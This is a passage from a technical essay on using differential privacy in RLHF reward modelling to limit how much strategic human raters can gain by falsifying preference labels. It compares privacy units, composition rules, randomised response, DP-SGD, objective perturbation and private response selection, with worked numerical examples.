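As a privacy guarantee, this is much weaker than making the reward model private. Zhang and colleagues point out that the privacy parameters add up over repeated samples, so a thousand responses at $\varepsilon_0 = 0.017$ amount to about 17. Anyone who collects enough responses can learn a lot about the training data. If the reward model is private, the company can draw as many responses as it likes from the resulting policy without weakening the guarantee.

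The accumulation affects a rater's incentives only if the rater cares about something other than the average. Suppose a rater wants a majority of the model's next 100,000 recommendations to favour one brand, and doesn't care how large the majority is. A lie that raises the brand's average share by only half a percentage point, from 49.75% to 50.25%, raises the chance of a majority over 100,000 independent responses from about 6% to about 94%. To limit what this rater can gain, the company has to make the policy itself private, which requires adding noise.

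## Whose influence is bounded: one comparison, one rater or a group

How much noise a company has to add depends on whose influence it wants to limit. In the theorem, the privacy unit is everything that one rater contributes. Most published methods for private RLHF protect a smaller unit, often a single label. Their $\varepsilon$ then limits only what a rater can gain by changing that one label, although a rater who labels fifty comparisons can change all fifty.

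### Labels, records and people

Chowdhury and colleagues aim to protect each individual labeler, but their definition of privacy compares two datasets that differ in the label of one sample. The definition matches this aim only if nobody labels more than one sample. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, also protect the label of one sample, but for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Both papers treat the text as public, so protecting it would only add noise.

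Label privacy also suits hired raters because the label is the only part of a comparison they can falsify.

Companies can also collect comparisons from the people who use their models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers an arrangement in which a user writes a prompt, the model produces two responses, and the user clicks the better one. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that privacy should then cover the prompt and both responses as well as the label. Their example is a prompt that could identify its author on its own, in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area asks about changing medication for Parkinson's disease.

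The choice between protecting labels and protecting whole records also affects incentives, because a user who writes the prompt decides what the comparison is about. Suppose a user sells a brand of hiking boots, and the model recommends that brand only if the reward model gives it a positive weight. Nobody else has asked about boots, so the weight starts at zero. The user would normally have asked for a soup recipe, but instead asks about boots and clicks the response that names the brand. The company protects labels by randomised response with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which keeps the click with probability 0.525, so the chance that the model recommends the brand rises from 0 to 52.5%.

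Label privacy still holds in this example because it compares only the two possible clicks on the boots question, which lead to a recommendation with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. Record privacy with the same $\varepsilon$ also compares the boots question with the soup question, so the switch could raise the chance of a recommendation by at most 0.05.

Neither unit limits the influence of a person who does this fifty times. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines two larger units that do. One covers all of a person's records, and the other covers all of their labels but treats the text as public. A company that wants approximately truthful feedback needs the first for users who write their own prompts, while the second is enough for hired raters.

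The meaning of "differ in one person's data" also varies between papers. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare a dataset that contains a person's data with one that does not. Their $\varepsilon$ directly limits what a rater can gain by taking part rather than staying away. But a rater who lies replaces one set of labels with another, which takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the theorem must use $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this raises the most a rater could gain by lying from 0.05 to 0.10.

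### From one comparison to one rater

Suppose a method protects each comparison with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and Rater 1 contributes $m$ comparisons. We can turn the honest dataset into the false one by changing a single comparison at a time. Let $p_j$ be the probability of some set of outcomes when $j$ comparisons are still honest. Each step applies the privacy condition once:

$$\begin{aligned}
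p_0 &\le e^{\varepsilon} p_1 + \delta \\
&\le e^{2\varepsilon} p_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta \\
&\;\;\vdots \\
&\le e^{m\varepsilon} p_m + \big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(m-1)\varepsilon}\big)\,\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

Summing the series in the last line gives the rater-level parameters:

$$\varepsilon_r = m\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_r = \delta\,\frac{e^{m\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

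This is the group privacy rule, applied to comparisons instead of people. The next table shows the result for a rater with 50 comparisons. The third column gives the bound $\tanh(\varepsilon_r/2)$ on the gain from lying, without the small addition for $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ per comparison | Rater-level $\varepsilon_r$ | Most the rater could gain | Factor by which $\delta$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
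| 0.5 | 25 | 1.00 | $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.99 | 1,402 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.46 | 85 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 53 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 is fairly strict for one label, since randomised response at that level flips 38% of labels. But it guarantees nothing for the rater as a whole. If $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ per comparison, the rater-level $\delta$ is more than a million, and a $\delta$ of 1 already allows any change.

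To reach a rater-level $\varepsilon_r$ of 0.1, the company must set $\varepsilon$ to 0.002 for each comparison. A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ then grows only to about 0.0005 and adds about 0.0005 to the most the rater could gain. Accuracy suffers, because randomised response with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ keeps 50.05% of labels and flips the rest.

Raters also differ in how much they contribute. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models on Enron emails and treated each sender as a person to protect. The median sender had written 2 emails and the most prolific 5,049. If raters contributed comparisons in the same pattern, at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ per comparison, the median rater would have an $\varepsilon_r$ of 0.004 and the most prolific an $\varepsilon_r$ of about 10, so the guarantee would be weakest for the rater with the most influence.

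One remedy is to cap the number of examples each person contributes. Chua and colleagues kept at most 2, 5 or 10 emails per sender and calculated the noise for that number. In RLHF, a cap of 50 comparisons per rater would discard nine tenths of the work of someone who labelled 500. Chua and colleagues also note that tighter conversions exist for DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks privately, which adds noise at each training step.

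### Raters who act together

By group privacy, if ten raters with $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$ want the same outcome and agree on a lie, each could gain up to 0.46. With fifty such raters, each could gain up to 0.99. To limit each rater's gain to 0.05 in a group of ten, the company needs $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$. If each rater labels 50 comparisons and the method protects comparisons separately, the company needs $\varepsilon = 0.0002$ per comparison.

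Such a group may be hard to sustain, because the theorem still applies to each member. Even if nine raters have already lied, the tenth gains at most 0.05 by joining them. If each rater expects to lose more than that by lying, for example because they risk losing the job, every member would do better to leave the lying to the others. An organiser who can see the labels can overcome this problem by paying each rater based directly on what they report.

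A company can also mistake one strategic person for many independent raters. Someone who opens ten accounts has the influence of ten raters. Likewise, if a contractor tells its 200 employees how to label, an $\varepsilon_r$ of 0.1 per employee adds up to 20 for the contractor. In these cases the privacy unit has to be the person or organisation that decides on the labels, and the company can enforce this only if it knows who that is.

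### Training on the same comparisons more than once

Composition applies whenever a company reuses the same data. Jiang and colleagues train for a single pass over the comparisons, and a second or third pass would double or triple their $\varepsilon$. Training in several stages has a similar effect. *PrivMedChat* (2026) trains a medical dialogue system on one collection of conversations, using it for supervised fine-tuning and again for the reward model, with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each stage. The final policy training also takes its prompts from these conversations. The reward model's $\varepsilon$ is therefore only part of the total.

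Screening raters also uses their data. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their choices and using those estimates to build the training data. If a company does this before private training, the training's privacy guarantee doesn't cover the selection. A user's choices could then affect whether the company uses that user's data, and possibly other people's.

A company can avoid adding up the privacy parameters by giving each stage different data. In one of the methods that Cho and Sun use for comparison, half of the comparisons train the reward model and the other half train the policy. Changing one record affects only one half, so both stages can use the full $\varepsilon$. This rule is called parallel composition. For rater-level privacy, it works only if all of a rater's comparisons go into the same half. If the company splits the comparisons at random,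 most raters end up in both halves, and the two stages' privacy parameters add up.

When a company does reuse the data, simple addition overstates the loss if there are many small steps. The standard improvement is advanced composition. For $T$ computations that are each $\varepsilon$-private with $\delta = 0$, and any positive $\delta'$, the whole sequence is $(\varepsilon', \delta')$-private with

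$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta')} + T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

The first term grows with the square root of $T$ instead of with $T$. With $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, a thousand refits of the reward model at $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ give a total of 1.62, compared with 10 from simple addition. But for twelve monthly refits at $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$, the formula gives 1.79, which is worse than the 1.2 from simple addition.

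A rater's incentives depend only on total variation distance, so we can skip $\varepsilon'$ and calculate that distance directly. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved that repeated randomised response is the worst case for any sequence of private computations. The most a rater could gain is therefore

$$\Pr\big[X > \tfrac{T}{2}\big] - \Pr\big[X < \tfrac{T}{2}\big],$$

where $X$ is the number of heads in $T$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The three calculations give these limits on the gain from lying:

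| | 12 refits at $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$ | 1,000 refits at $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Advanced composition, $\delta' = 10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct calculation | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The direct limit applies even if the rater's utility depends on all the models together in some complicated way. But many raters would care about each model only while it is in use. If the company fits each model from the comparisons without starting from an earlier model, then at $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$ a lie gains at most 0.05 of what is at stake each month, and therefore at most 0.05 of what is at stake over the year or any other number of months.

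The coin calculation also works for a rater whose 50 labels each go through their own randomised response. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per label it gives a gain of 0.92, so a tighter bound would not have made the guarantee in the earlier table useful. A rater could gain that much if they were the only one to label some topic and their majority verdict decided how the model handles it. But an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.018 per label is enough to hold the gain to 0.05, nine times the 0.002 that group privacy requires.

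Group privacy is stricter because it has to cover methods that add noise only once, to a total. Fifty false labels then all shift the total in the same direction, with only one draw of noise to mask the shift. If the company adds Laplace noise to a count of labels, with $\varepsilon = 0.018$ for each label, the rater could gain up to 0.36 from fifty false labels.

### Methods that protect a whole rater

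Much of the work on private learning from preferences protects single labels or records rather than all of a rater's comparisons. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, protect single labels, as do Chowdhury and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) randomises each label separately. Cho and Sun protect single records, as does *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which proposes training on artificial comparisons instead of real ones. All of these methods can still give a rater-level guarantee through the conversion above, but it will be weak for a rater with many comparisons unless the original $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

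Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed their method, AUP-RLHF, for privacy at the rater level. They first showed that randomised response does badly there because each label gets a privacy budget of only $\varepsilon_r/m$, so the estimate of the reward weights becomes less accurate as raters contribute more labels. AUP-RLHF averages the effect of each rater's labels before adding noise, so extra labels from the same rater can improve the estimate.

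In their summarisation experiment, 1,800 people contributed 50 comparisons each, and $\varepsilon_r$ was 3 or 8. Both values are far too high to keep the incentive to lie small, since a rater could gain up to 0.91 by lying at 3 and up to 0.999 at 8. Quality was already poor at $\varepsilon_r = 3$, where every private method they tested lost more than half of its head-to-head comparisons with the model from before preference training.

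Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to protect either a single comparison or all of one person's comparisons in a simpler task, ranking a fixed list of items. One of their methods counts each item's wins, adds Laplace noise to each count, and ranks the items by the noisy counts. To protect one comparison, the noise has scale $2/\varepsilon$, because changing a comparison can take a win from one item and give it to another. To protect all $m$ comparisons from one person, the scale must be on the order of $m/\varepsilon_r$.

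Suppose $k$ people each compare $m$ randomly chosen pairs from a list of $q$ items, and $m$ stays fixed. The method finds the correct top group with high probability if the average win rates of the last item inside the group and the first one outside differ by at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\log q}{k}} + \frac{q\log q}{k\,\varepsilon_r}.$$

The first term is the error without privacy, and the second comes from the noise. Cai and colleagues proved that no private method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They obtained the same rate for a second method, which adds noise to the maximum likelihood fit of a Bradley–Terry model.

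The error grows with the number of items when the method protects individuals, but shrinks when it protects single comparisons. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of privacy reduce accuracy to fundamentally different degrees, but much of the contrast comes from how they assume the data are collected. In their analysis of single comparisons, every pair of items has the same chance of appearing, so a longer list brings more comparisons for each item. In their analysis of individuals, the number of comparisons is fixed, so a longer list leaves fewer for each item. If $c$ is the number of comparisons per item and $m$ is fixed, both rates reduce to $\sqrt{\log q / c} + \log q/(c\,\varepsilon)$, up to constants.

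Cai and colleagues tried the individual-level methods on two surveys, one in which 303 students compared all 15 pairs of six European universities, and another in which 98 students each made up to six comparisons between statements about immigrants. In both, the private rankings could come close to the rankings without noise. Across all their experiments, Cai and colleagues suggest that $\varepsilon = 2.5$ may be a good balance between privacy and accuracy, and note that Apple, LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau use similar or higher values. But at 2.5 the general bound still allows a rater to gain up to 0.85 by lying, so a reasonable privacy level can provide almost no guarantee against the incentive to lie.

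Another obstacle to using these results for strategic raters is that they assume all raters have the same preferences. Cai and colleagues assume that any two people who compare the same pair have the same probability of choosing each item, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues assume one set of reward weights for all raters. If raters all want the same thing, an accurate reward model serves them all and nobody has a reason to lie, whereas in the opening example Rater 1 lied because Rater 2 wanted something different.

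The incentive bound holds even when raters disagree, but the accuracy results depend on shared preferences. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* allows preferences to vary between users or groups of users, but it protects only single records. None of these papers shows how well a reward model with rater-level privacy serves people whose preferences conflict.

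## Where the noise is added and what each method does to a strategic rater

The limit on what a rater can gain depends only on the rater-level $\varepsilon$, so it is the same for every method that reaches that level. A company can add noise to the labels, the training loss, each training step, or the final choice. These methods differ in whether raters can avoid the noise and in how often the company can reuse the data.

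| Method | Input | Random step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | One label at a time | Flip the label with a fixed probability | A noisy dataset |
| Objective perturbation | All the raw labels | Add one random term to the training loss | Private reward weights |
| DP-SGD | Small batches of raw comparisons | Limit each gradient and add noise at every step | Private reward weights |
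| Random selection | Rewards or votes | Draw with probability proportional to the exponentiated score | One response or one policy |

Unless an example mentions more, each rater below supplies one label.

### Randomised response and its correction

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, randomised response keeps 52.5% of labels and flips the rest. If 80% of raters prefer response B to response A, only about 51.5% of the noisy labels favour B. A reward model fitted to those labels without correction would give the two responses almost equal rewards.

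Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with a "de-biased" training loss. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write the loss in a form that makes the correction easy to see. Let $y$ be 1 if the rater prefers B and 0 if the rater prefers A, and let $z$ be the label after randomisation. In place of $y$, the company trains on

$$\tilde y = c(\varepsilon)\left(z - \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right), \qquad c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

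At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $c(\varepsilon)$ is about 20, so $\tilde y$ is 10.51 when the noisy label is B and −9.51 when it is A. If the rater chose B, the average of $\tilde y$ is 0.525 × 10.51 − 0.475 × 9.51 = 1. If the rater chose A, the average is 0. The correction therefore recovers the original label on average, although any single value of $\tilde y$ is off by about 10.

It also restores the full effect of a lie. Changing a label from A to B raises the average of $\tilde y$ by exactly 1, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. In the earlier example, one of a thousand raters adds 0.27/1000 to a favourite's share by exaggerating. If the model chooses each response in proportion to its estimated share of the votes, the exaggeration still adds 0.27/1000 on average under de-biased randomised response. This rater's utility is linear in the estimated share as long as that share stays between 0 and 1, so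 only the average matters and the noise does not reduce the rater's incentive to exaggerate.

This doesn't contradict the incentive theorem, because the correction also widens the range of possible outcomes. The rater's contribution to the estimated share now lies between −9.51/1000 and 10.51/1000. The theorem limits the gain to the width of that range times $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, and $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ is exactly $1/c(\varepsilon)$:

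$$\frac{c(\varepsilon)}{1000} \times \tanh(\varepsilon/2) = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

That is what a rater gains by changing a label from A to B when there is no noise. Reducing $\varepsilon$ decreases one factor and increases the other by the same amount.

The noise does restrain raters when the policy adopts the winner. Suppose the earlier vote among 101 raters, 100 of them evenly split, is between A and B, and the company follows the majority of the noisy labels, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The last label matters only if the other 100 noisy labels tie, which has a probability of about 8%. Even then, changing the label the rater submits changes the noisy label with a probability of 5%. The lie therefore raises B's chance of winning by 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points, well under the general limit of 5 points.

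Switching to another estimator doesn't solve the problem with averages. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that ordinary maximum likelihood, without a de-biased loss, does nearly as well as any method can, provided the company calculates the probability of each noisy label instead of each true one. (Chowdhury and colleagues had been able to bound its error only when $\varepsilon$ was fairly large.) But an estimator that responds correctly when raters really change their minds must respond the same way when they only pretend to, because the labels are identical.

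Jiang and colleagues apply the same kind of correction inside direct preference optimization. They observed that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a vector that depends only on the text and the current model. Their method therefore randomises a single number, the gradient's coefficient along that vector. The correct coefficients for the two labels differ by 1. The method replaces the correct coefficient with one of two values that differ by $c(\varepsilon)$, chosen at random so that the average is still correct. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a comparison whose correct coefficient is 0.5 gets either about 10 or about −10. The company avoids adding noise to billions of parameters, but a false label has the same average effect on each training step as it would without the noise.

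### Raters who bypass the randomiser

Who runs the randomiser matters as much as the amount of noise. In local differential privacy, each person's own device adds the noise, so the company never sees the true answer. Google and Apple have collected user data this way. This protects people from a company they don't trust, but it relies on them not to tamper with the software.

Suppose a rater in the previous example rewrites the app so that it always sends a vote for B. A supporter of A who reports honestly through the randomiser adds 0 to the corrected total on average, and one who lies through it adds 1. A rater who sends B directly adds 10.51. Bypassing the randomiser gives a rater's message about twenty times the weight of an ordinary label, because sending B instead of A changes the total by $c(\varepsilon)$, about 20, whereas changing the label fed into the randomiser changes it by only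 1 on average.

Honest raters are also tempted to bypass the randomiser. In the vote among 101 raters, a supporter of B who follows the rules sends a vote for B only 52.5% of the time. Sending it every time raises B's chance of winning by about 3.8 percentage points, nearly ten times what an opponent could gain by lying to the randomiser. The incentive theorem doesn't cover this manipulation because it only compares the inputs a rater might give the private method, and the randomiser is that method.

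Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that better statistics can't solve the problem. If $g$ of $n$ users send whatever they like, the possible error in an estimated share grows by roughly $g/(\varepsilon n)$, compared with $g/n$ if they only lie about their data. This holds for every local method in which each user sends a single message. The error is larger because privacy makes each message almost independent of the user's answer. The company has to infer large differences in opinion from small differences in the messages, so a few false messages look just like a large change in opinion.

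The vulnerability grows with the number of possible answers. For a question with $q$ answers, Cheu and colleagues found that manipulation can distort the estimated distribution by about $\sqrt{q}\,g/(\varepsilon n)$, and that some popular methods are worse. Preference data has the same problem if raters choose the best of several responses instead of the better of two. Chowdhury and colleagues extend randomised response to $K$ responses by keeping the rater's choice with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)$ and otherwise picking one of the others at random. The weight of a bypassed message then becomes

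$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

which is about 39 for four responses at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

In recent work on language models, Weng and colleagues find the same asymmetry when a fraction $\alpha$ of labels is false. False labels that enter before randomisation add an error proportional to $\alpha$ that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, while those that enter afterwards add an error proportional to $c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha$. With 1% false labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these errors are 0.01 and 0.20, apart from a common factor, and collecting more data reduces neither.

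Weng and colleagues assume that chance determines which labels become false. Strategic raters choose where to lie, so they are more like the attacker Zhou and colleagues analyse, who reads the whole dataset before deciding which labels to change. Zhou and colleagues' result has the same extra factor of $c(\varepsilon)$ for changes made after randomisation. But unless the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space, their bound on the damage grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of false labels. If 1% of labels are false, this term is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

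Cheu and colleagues suggest software that proves each device ran the correct program, or cryptography that lets many devices act together like one trusted computer. A company that wants honest feedback and doesn't need to hide the labels from itself can more easily collect the true labels and add the noise on its own servers. As *Square$\chi$PO* (2025) notes, false labels can then enter only before the privacy step. Because the company holds the true labels, it also no longer has to randomise them one by one.

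### One random term in the training loss

Chowdhury and colleagues use objective perturbation when a trusted company holds the raw labels. The company draws a random vector $w$, with an independent Gaussian value for each of the $d$ features, and chooses the reward weights that minimise

$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + w^{\top}\theta .$$

The middle term keeps the weights small. The last term tilts the loss in a random direction, which moves its minimum. If every feature list has length at most $L$, the Gaussian values need a standard deviation of

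$$s = \frac{L\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta) + 4\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $s$ is about 99.

With a linear reward, a false label also tilts the loss. Let $v_i$ be the features of response B minus those of response A in comparison $i$. The training loss is then

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{v_i^{\top}\theta}\big) - \Big(\sum_i y_i v_i\Big)^{\!\top}\theta .$$

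The labels appear only in the second sum, so the final weights depend on them only through the noisy total $\sum_i y_i v_i - w$. Changing one label changes the gradient of the loss by $v_i$, whose length is at most $2L$.

This lets us calculate the most a rater could gain directly. If a rater's false labels shift the total by a distance $\Delta$, the total variation distance between the honest and dishonest totals is

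$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. One false label shifts the total by at most 2, so with $s = 99$ it can gain at most 0.008. The general formula for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows 0.05. A rater with 50 labels that all push in the same direction can shift the total by 100, which raises the limit to 0.39. To bring it back down to 0.05, the company would need to raise $s$ to about 800.

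Chowdhury and colleagues caution that their privacy proof covers only the exact minimum of the loss, whereas practical training stops close to it. They suggest also adding some noise to the final weights. If the reward is linear and the text is public, the company can instead use the formula above to calculate the noisy total first, delete the raw labels, and then minimise the loss with any optimiser. The minimisation is then post-processing, so stopping it early doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

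Raters can't bypass this noise, because the company draws $w$. But the noise is zero on average, so a rater who cares only about the average reward weights gains roughly as much from lying as they would without it.

### Noisy training steps and a private reward model

The shortcut of adding noise to a total works only if the reward is linear and its features stay fixed, whereas DP-SGD works for any model that learns from gradients. As Cho and Sun describe it, each training step takes a small batch of comparisons and calculates a separate gradient for each one. If a gradient is longer than some threshold $C$, the company clips it to length $C$. With $C = 2$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a fifth of its length but keeps its direction. The company then averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and updates the weights. Clipping limits the influence of each comparison,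 so the company can work out how much noise it needs.

Cho and Sun recommend DP-SGD for a linear reward head, a single layer of weights on top of a frozen language model. The gradient from one comparison is then at most as long as the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. That difference can't exceed $2L$ if neither vector is longer than $L$, a limit the company can enforce by rescaling the features. If the company sets the clipping threshold $C$ to $2L$, clipping never changes a gradient, and only the noise does.

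That choice keeps training accurate, but it does not limit the effect of a well-chosen lie, which can be large because surprising labels change the weights most. If the two feature lists differ by 2, a label to which the model assigns 95% probability has a gradient of length 0.1, and the opposite label has one of length 1.9. With $C = 0.1$, both labels would change the weights equally. This would weaken a surprising lie, but it would equally weaken honest labels that contradict the model, and Cho and Sun warn that frequent clipping biases training.

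To limit a rater's total influence, the company has to clip the combined gradient of all the rater's comparisons, as AUP-RLHF does, instead of each comparison's gradient separately. A false label can also affect every step whose batch includes it, so the company must count the privacy loss over all of training. Cho and Sun use Opacus for this, a software library that calculates the noise needed for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

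Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. One reason is that gradients for training a policy contain the term

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

which can become very large when the policy rarely produces the response $y$. Clipping would then distort many training steps. Noise in the policy's own parameters can also make the model worse than it was before preference training. Adding noise in only one stage also avoids splitting the data or the privacy budget between two.

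The argument about large gradients depends on comparing a small reward head with a full policy network. If the policy is also linear, with $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}$, then $\nabla \log \pi$ is the response's features minus their average under the policy, so its length is also at most $2L$. The advantage therefore comes largely from training a small layer on fixed features, which a company could do for either the reward or the policy.

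Once the reward model is private, Cho and Sun no longer use the comparisons. For a large language model, they use best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the reference model generates $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A small change in the rewards can change which response is returned, but the selection is post-processing, so the limit on a rater's gain still holds.

### Going back to the raw data

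A single non-private step later can remove this protection. Suppose a company trains its reward model with a rater-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and uses it to produce two policies, P and Q. To decide which to release, an engineer counts how many of the original labels agree with each policy. If the two are tied without Rater 1's label, that label decides which policy the company releases. The private training limited Rater 1's gain to 0.05, but the count raises the limit to 1. The count has an infinite $\varepsilon$, so by composition the training and the count together do too.

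Less obvious decisions can do the same thing. An engineer may stop training when the loss on the raw labels stops falling, or try several learning rates and keep the one that fits those labels best. Either decision gives the labels another way to influence the policy, even though nobody trains on them again.

With randomised response, the company can save the noisy dataset, delete the original and make as many passes as it likes without increasing the total $\varepsilon$. Weng and colleagues point out that both training and policy selection are post-processing if they use only the randomised labels. The company can also reuse the noisy total from objective perturbation without increasing $\varepsilon$. DP-SGD and the method of Jiang and colleagues draw new noise on each pass, so extra passes add to the total $\varepsilon$.

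If the company wants to choose between P and Q using the raw labels, it can make that choice private as well. It could let each rater cast one vote and apply the exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which brings the total $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. It could also ask new raters, who would influence only the final choice.

### Random selection of responses

If the exponential mechanism chooses a whole policy, the policy is differentially private. But a company can't list and score every possible language model, so this approach suits a choice among a few finished candidates. Random selection is much easier for individual responses.

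*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds noise during best-of-$N$ sampling. The reference model writes $N$ responses, and a reward model trained without noise scores them. The system then adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and returns the response with the highest total. This procedure is equivalent to the exponential mechanism with the reward as the score. If one person's data can change any reward by at most $\Delta_r$, a Gumbel scale of $2\Delta_r/\varepsilon$ makes the returned response $\varepsilon$-private.

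For example, suppose $\Delta_r = 0.1$ and two responses have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, which Rater 1 can swap by lying. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Gumbel scale is 2, and the lie raises the second response's chance of being chosen from 48.75% to 51.25%, just as a single vote did under the exponential mechanism.

As $N$ grows, this method approaches the ideal policy of KL-regularised RLHF with $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\Delta_r)$, or 0.5 in the example. Zhang and colleagues' result on KL regularisation is based on this connection. The guarantee again covers only one sampled response, so it does not cover publishing the model's weights. It also does not cover a model that always returns its most probable response, because this removes the randomness that provided the privacy.

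Jain and colleagues add up the privacy loss over a series of queries and stop answering when it reaches a fixed total. In one of their experiments, that total is 50, which is too large for privacy to usefully limit a rater's gain from the whole series. The limit for a single response still applies to a rater who cares about the average response.

A larger difficulty is finding $\Delta_r$, the most that one person's data can change any reward. Jain and colleagues assume that the company knows it, but usually nobody can prove a useful limit for a deep reward model trained without noise. Even a linear reward can change a lot if only one rater has labelled some topic.

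Zhang and colleagues show that a cautious policy can help in that case. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of any response unlike those in the data. In their simplest setting, people give each response a numerical rating, and the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_r}$, where $N_r$ is the number of ratings that response received. Suppose 10,000 people gave an ordinary response an average rating of 0.5, and a single rater gave a 1 to a response that promotes a brand of hiking boots. If the reference model produces both equally often and $\beta = 10$, a policy without the penalty picks the promotional response 99.3% of the time. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{N_r}$, the ordinary response scores 0.49 and the promotional one scores 0, so the policy picks the promotional one 0.7% of the time.

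The rater still has a large influence on the estimated reward, but the policy rarely acts on it. The small probability of choosing such a response becomes part of the privacy parameter $\delta$. The drawback is that the policy treats an honest specialist the same way as a seller of boots. If only one person knows enough to judge a topic, their labels will have little effect on the policy until others agree.

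### When a company can do without noise

If many people label every topic, each rater's influence may already be small. Suppose the company minimises the average loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, without any noise. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights it finds when Rater 1 is honest and $\hat\theta'$ the weights after one false label. The false label changes the gradient of the average loss by $v_i/n$ at every point, so the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is no longer zero but has length $\|v_i\|/n$. Because of the penalty, the gradient must change by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance between two sets of weights. Therefore

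$$\|\hat\theta' - \hat\theta\| \;\le\; \frac{\|v_i\|}{\lambda n} \;\le\; \frac{2L}{\lambda n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, one false label moves the weights by at most 0.002, and fifty move them by at most 0.1. Each reward changes by at most as much as the weights do. If the policy has $\beta = 1$, a rater can therefore gain at most 0.05 from fifty false labels, and the only noise needed is the ordinary sampling of responses.

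The similar limit from Zhang and colleagues relies on good coverage of the feature space instead of a penalty. Good coverage makes the training loss curve upwards steeply enough to hold the weights in place, which avoids the main drawback of a strong penalty, that it pulls all the weights towards zero. When $L = 1$, the data's contribution to the curvature of the average loss is at most $1/d$ on average across the features. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ shrinks a typical weight by about a tenth with ten features, where that contribution is at most 0.1, and by about nine tenths with a thousand features, where it is at most 0.001.

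Small shifts in the weights still matter if the policy always picks the response with the higher reward. A shift of 0.002 can change the reward gap between two responses by up to 0.004. That is too little to change which response wins when the gap is 0.3, but when the gap is 0.001, a single false label can change the winner. Approximate truthfulness requires a rater's gain from lying to be small whatever the other raters report, even if their reports produce a near tie, so the company needs to add noise in this case.

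On average, though, noise may not reduce the gain from lying. Suppose the gap is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a lie can shift it by 0.004. Without noise, the lie changes the winner 0.4% of the time. Now add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.04, which makes the gap private at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a near tie, the lie now changes the probability of winning by about 5 percentage points instead of 100. But it also has some effect when the gap is 0.02 or 0.05, which it didn't without noise. Averaged over all possible gaps, the lie still changes the winner 0.4% of the time.

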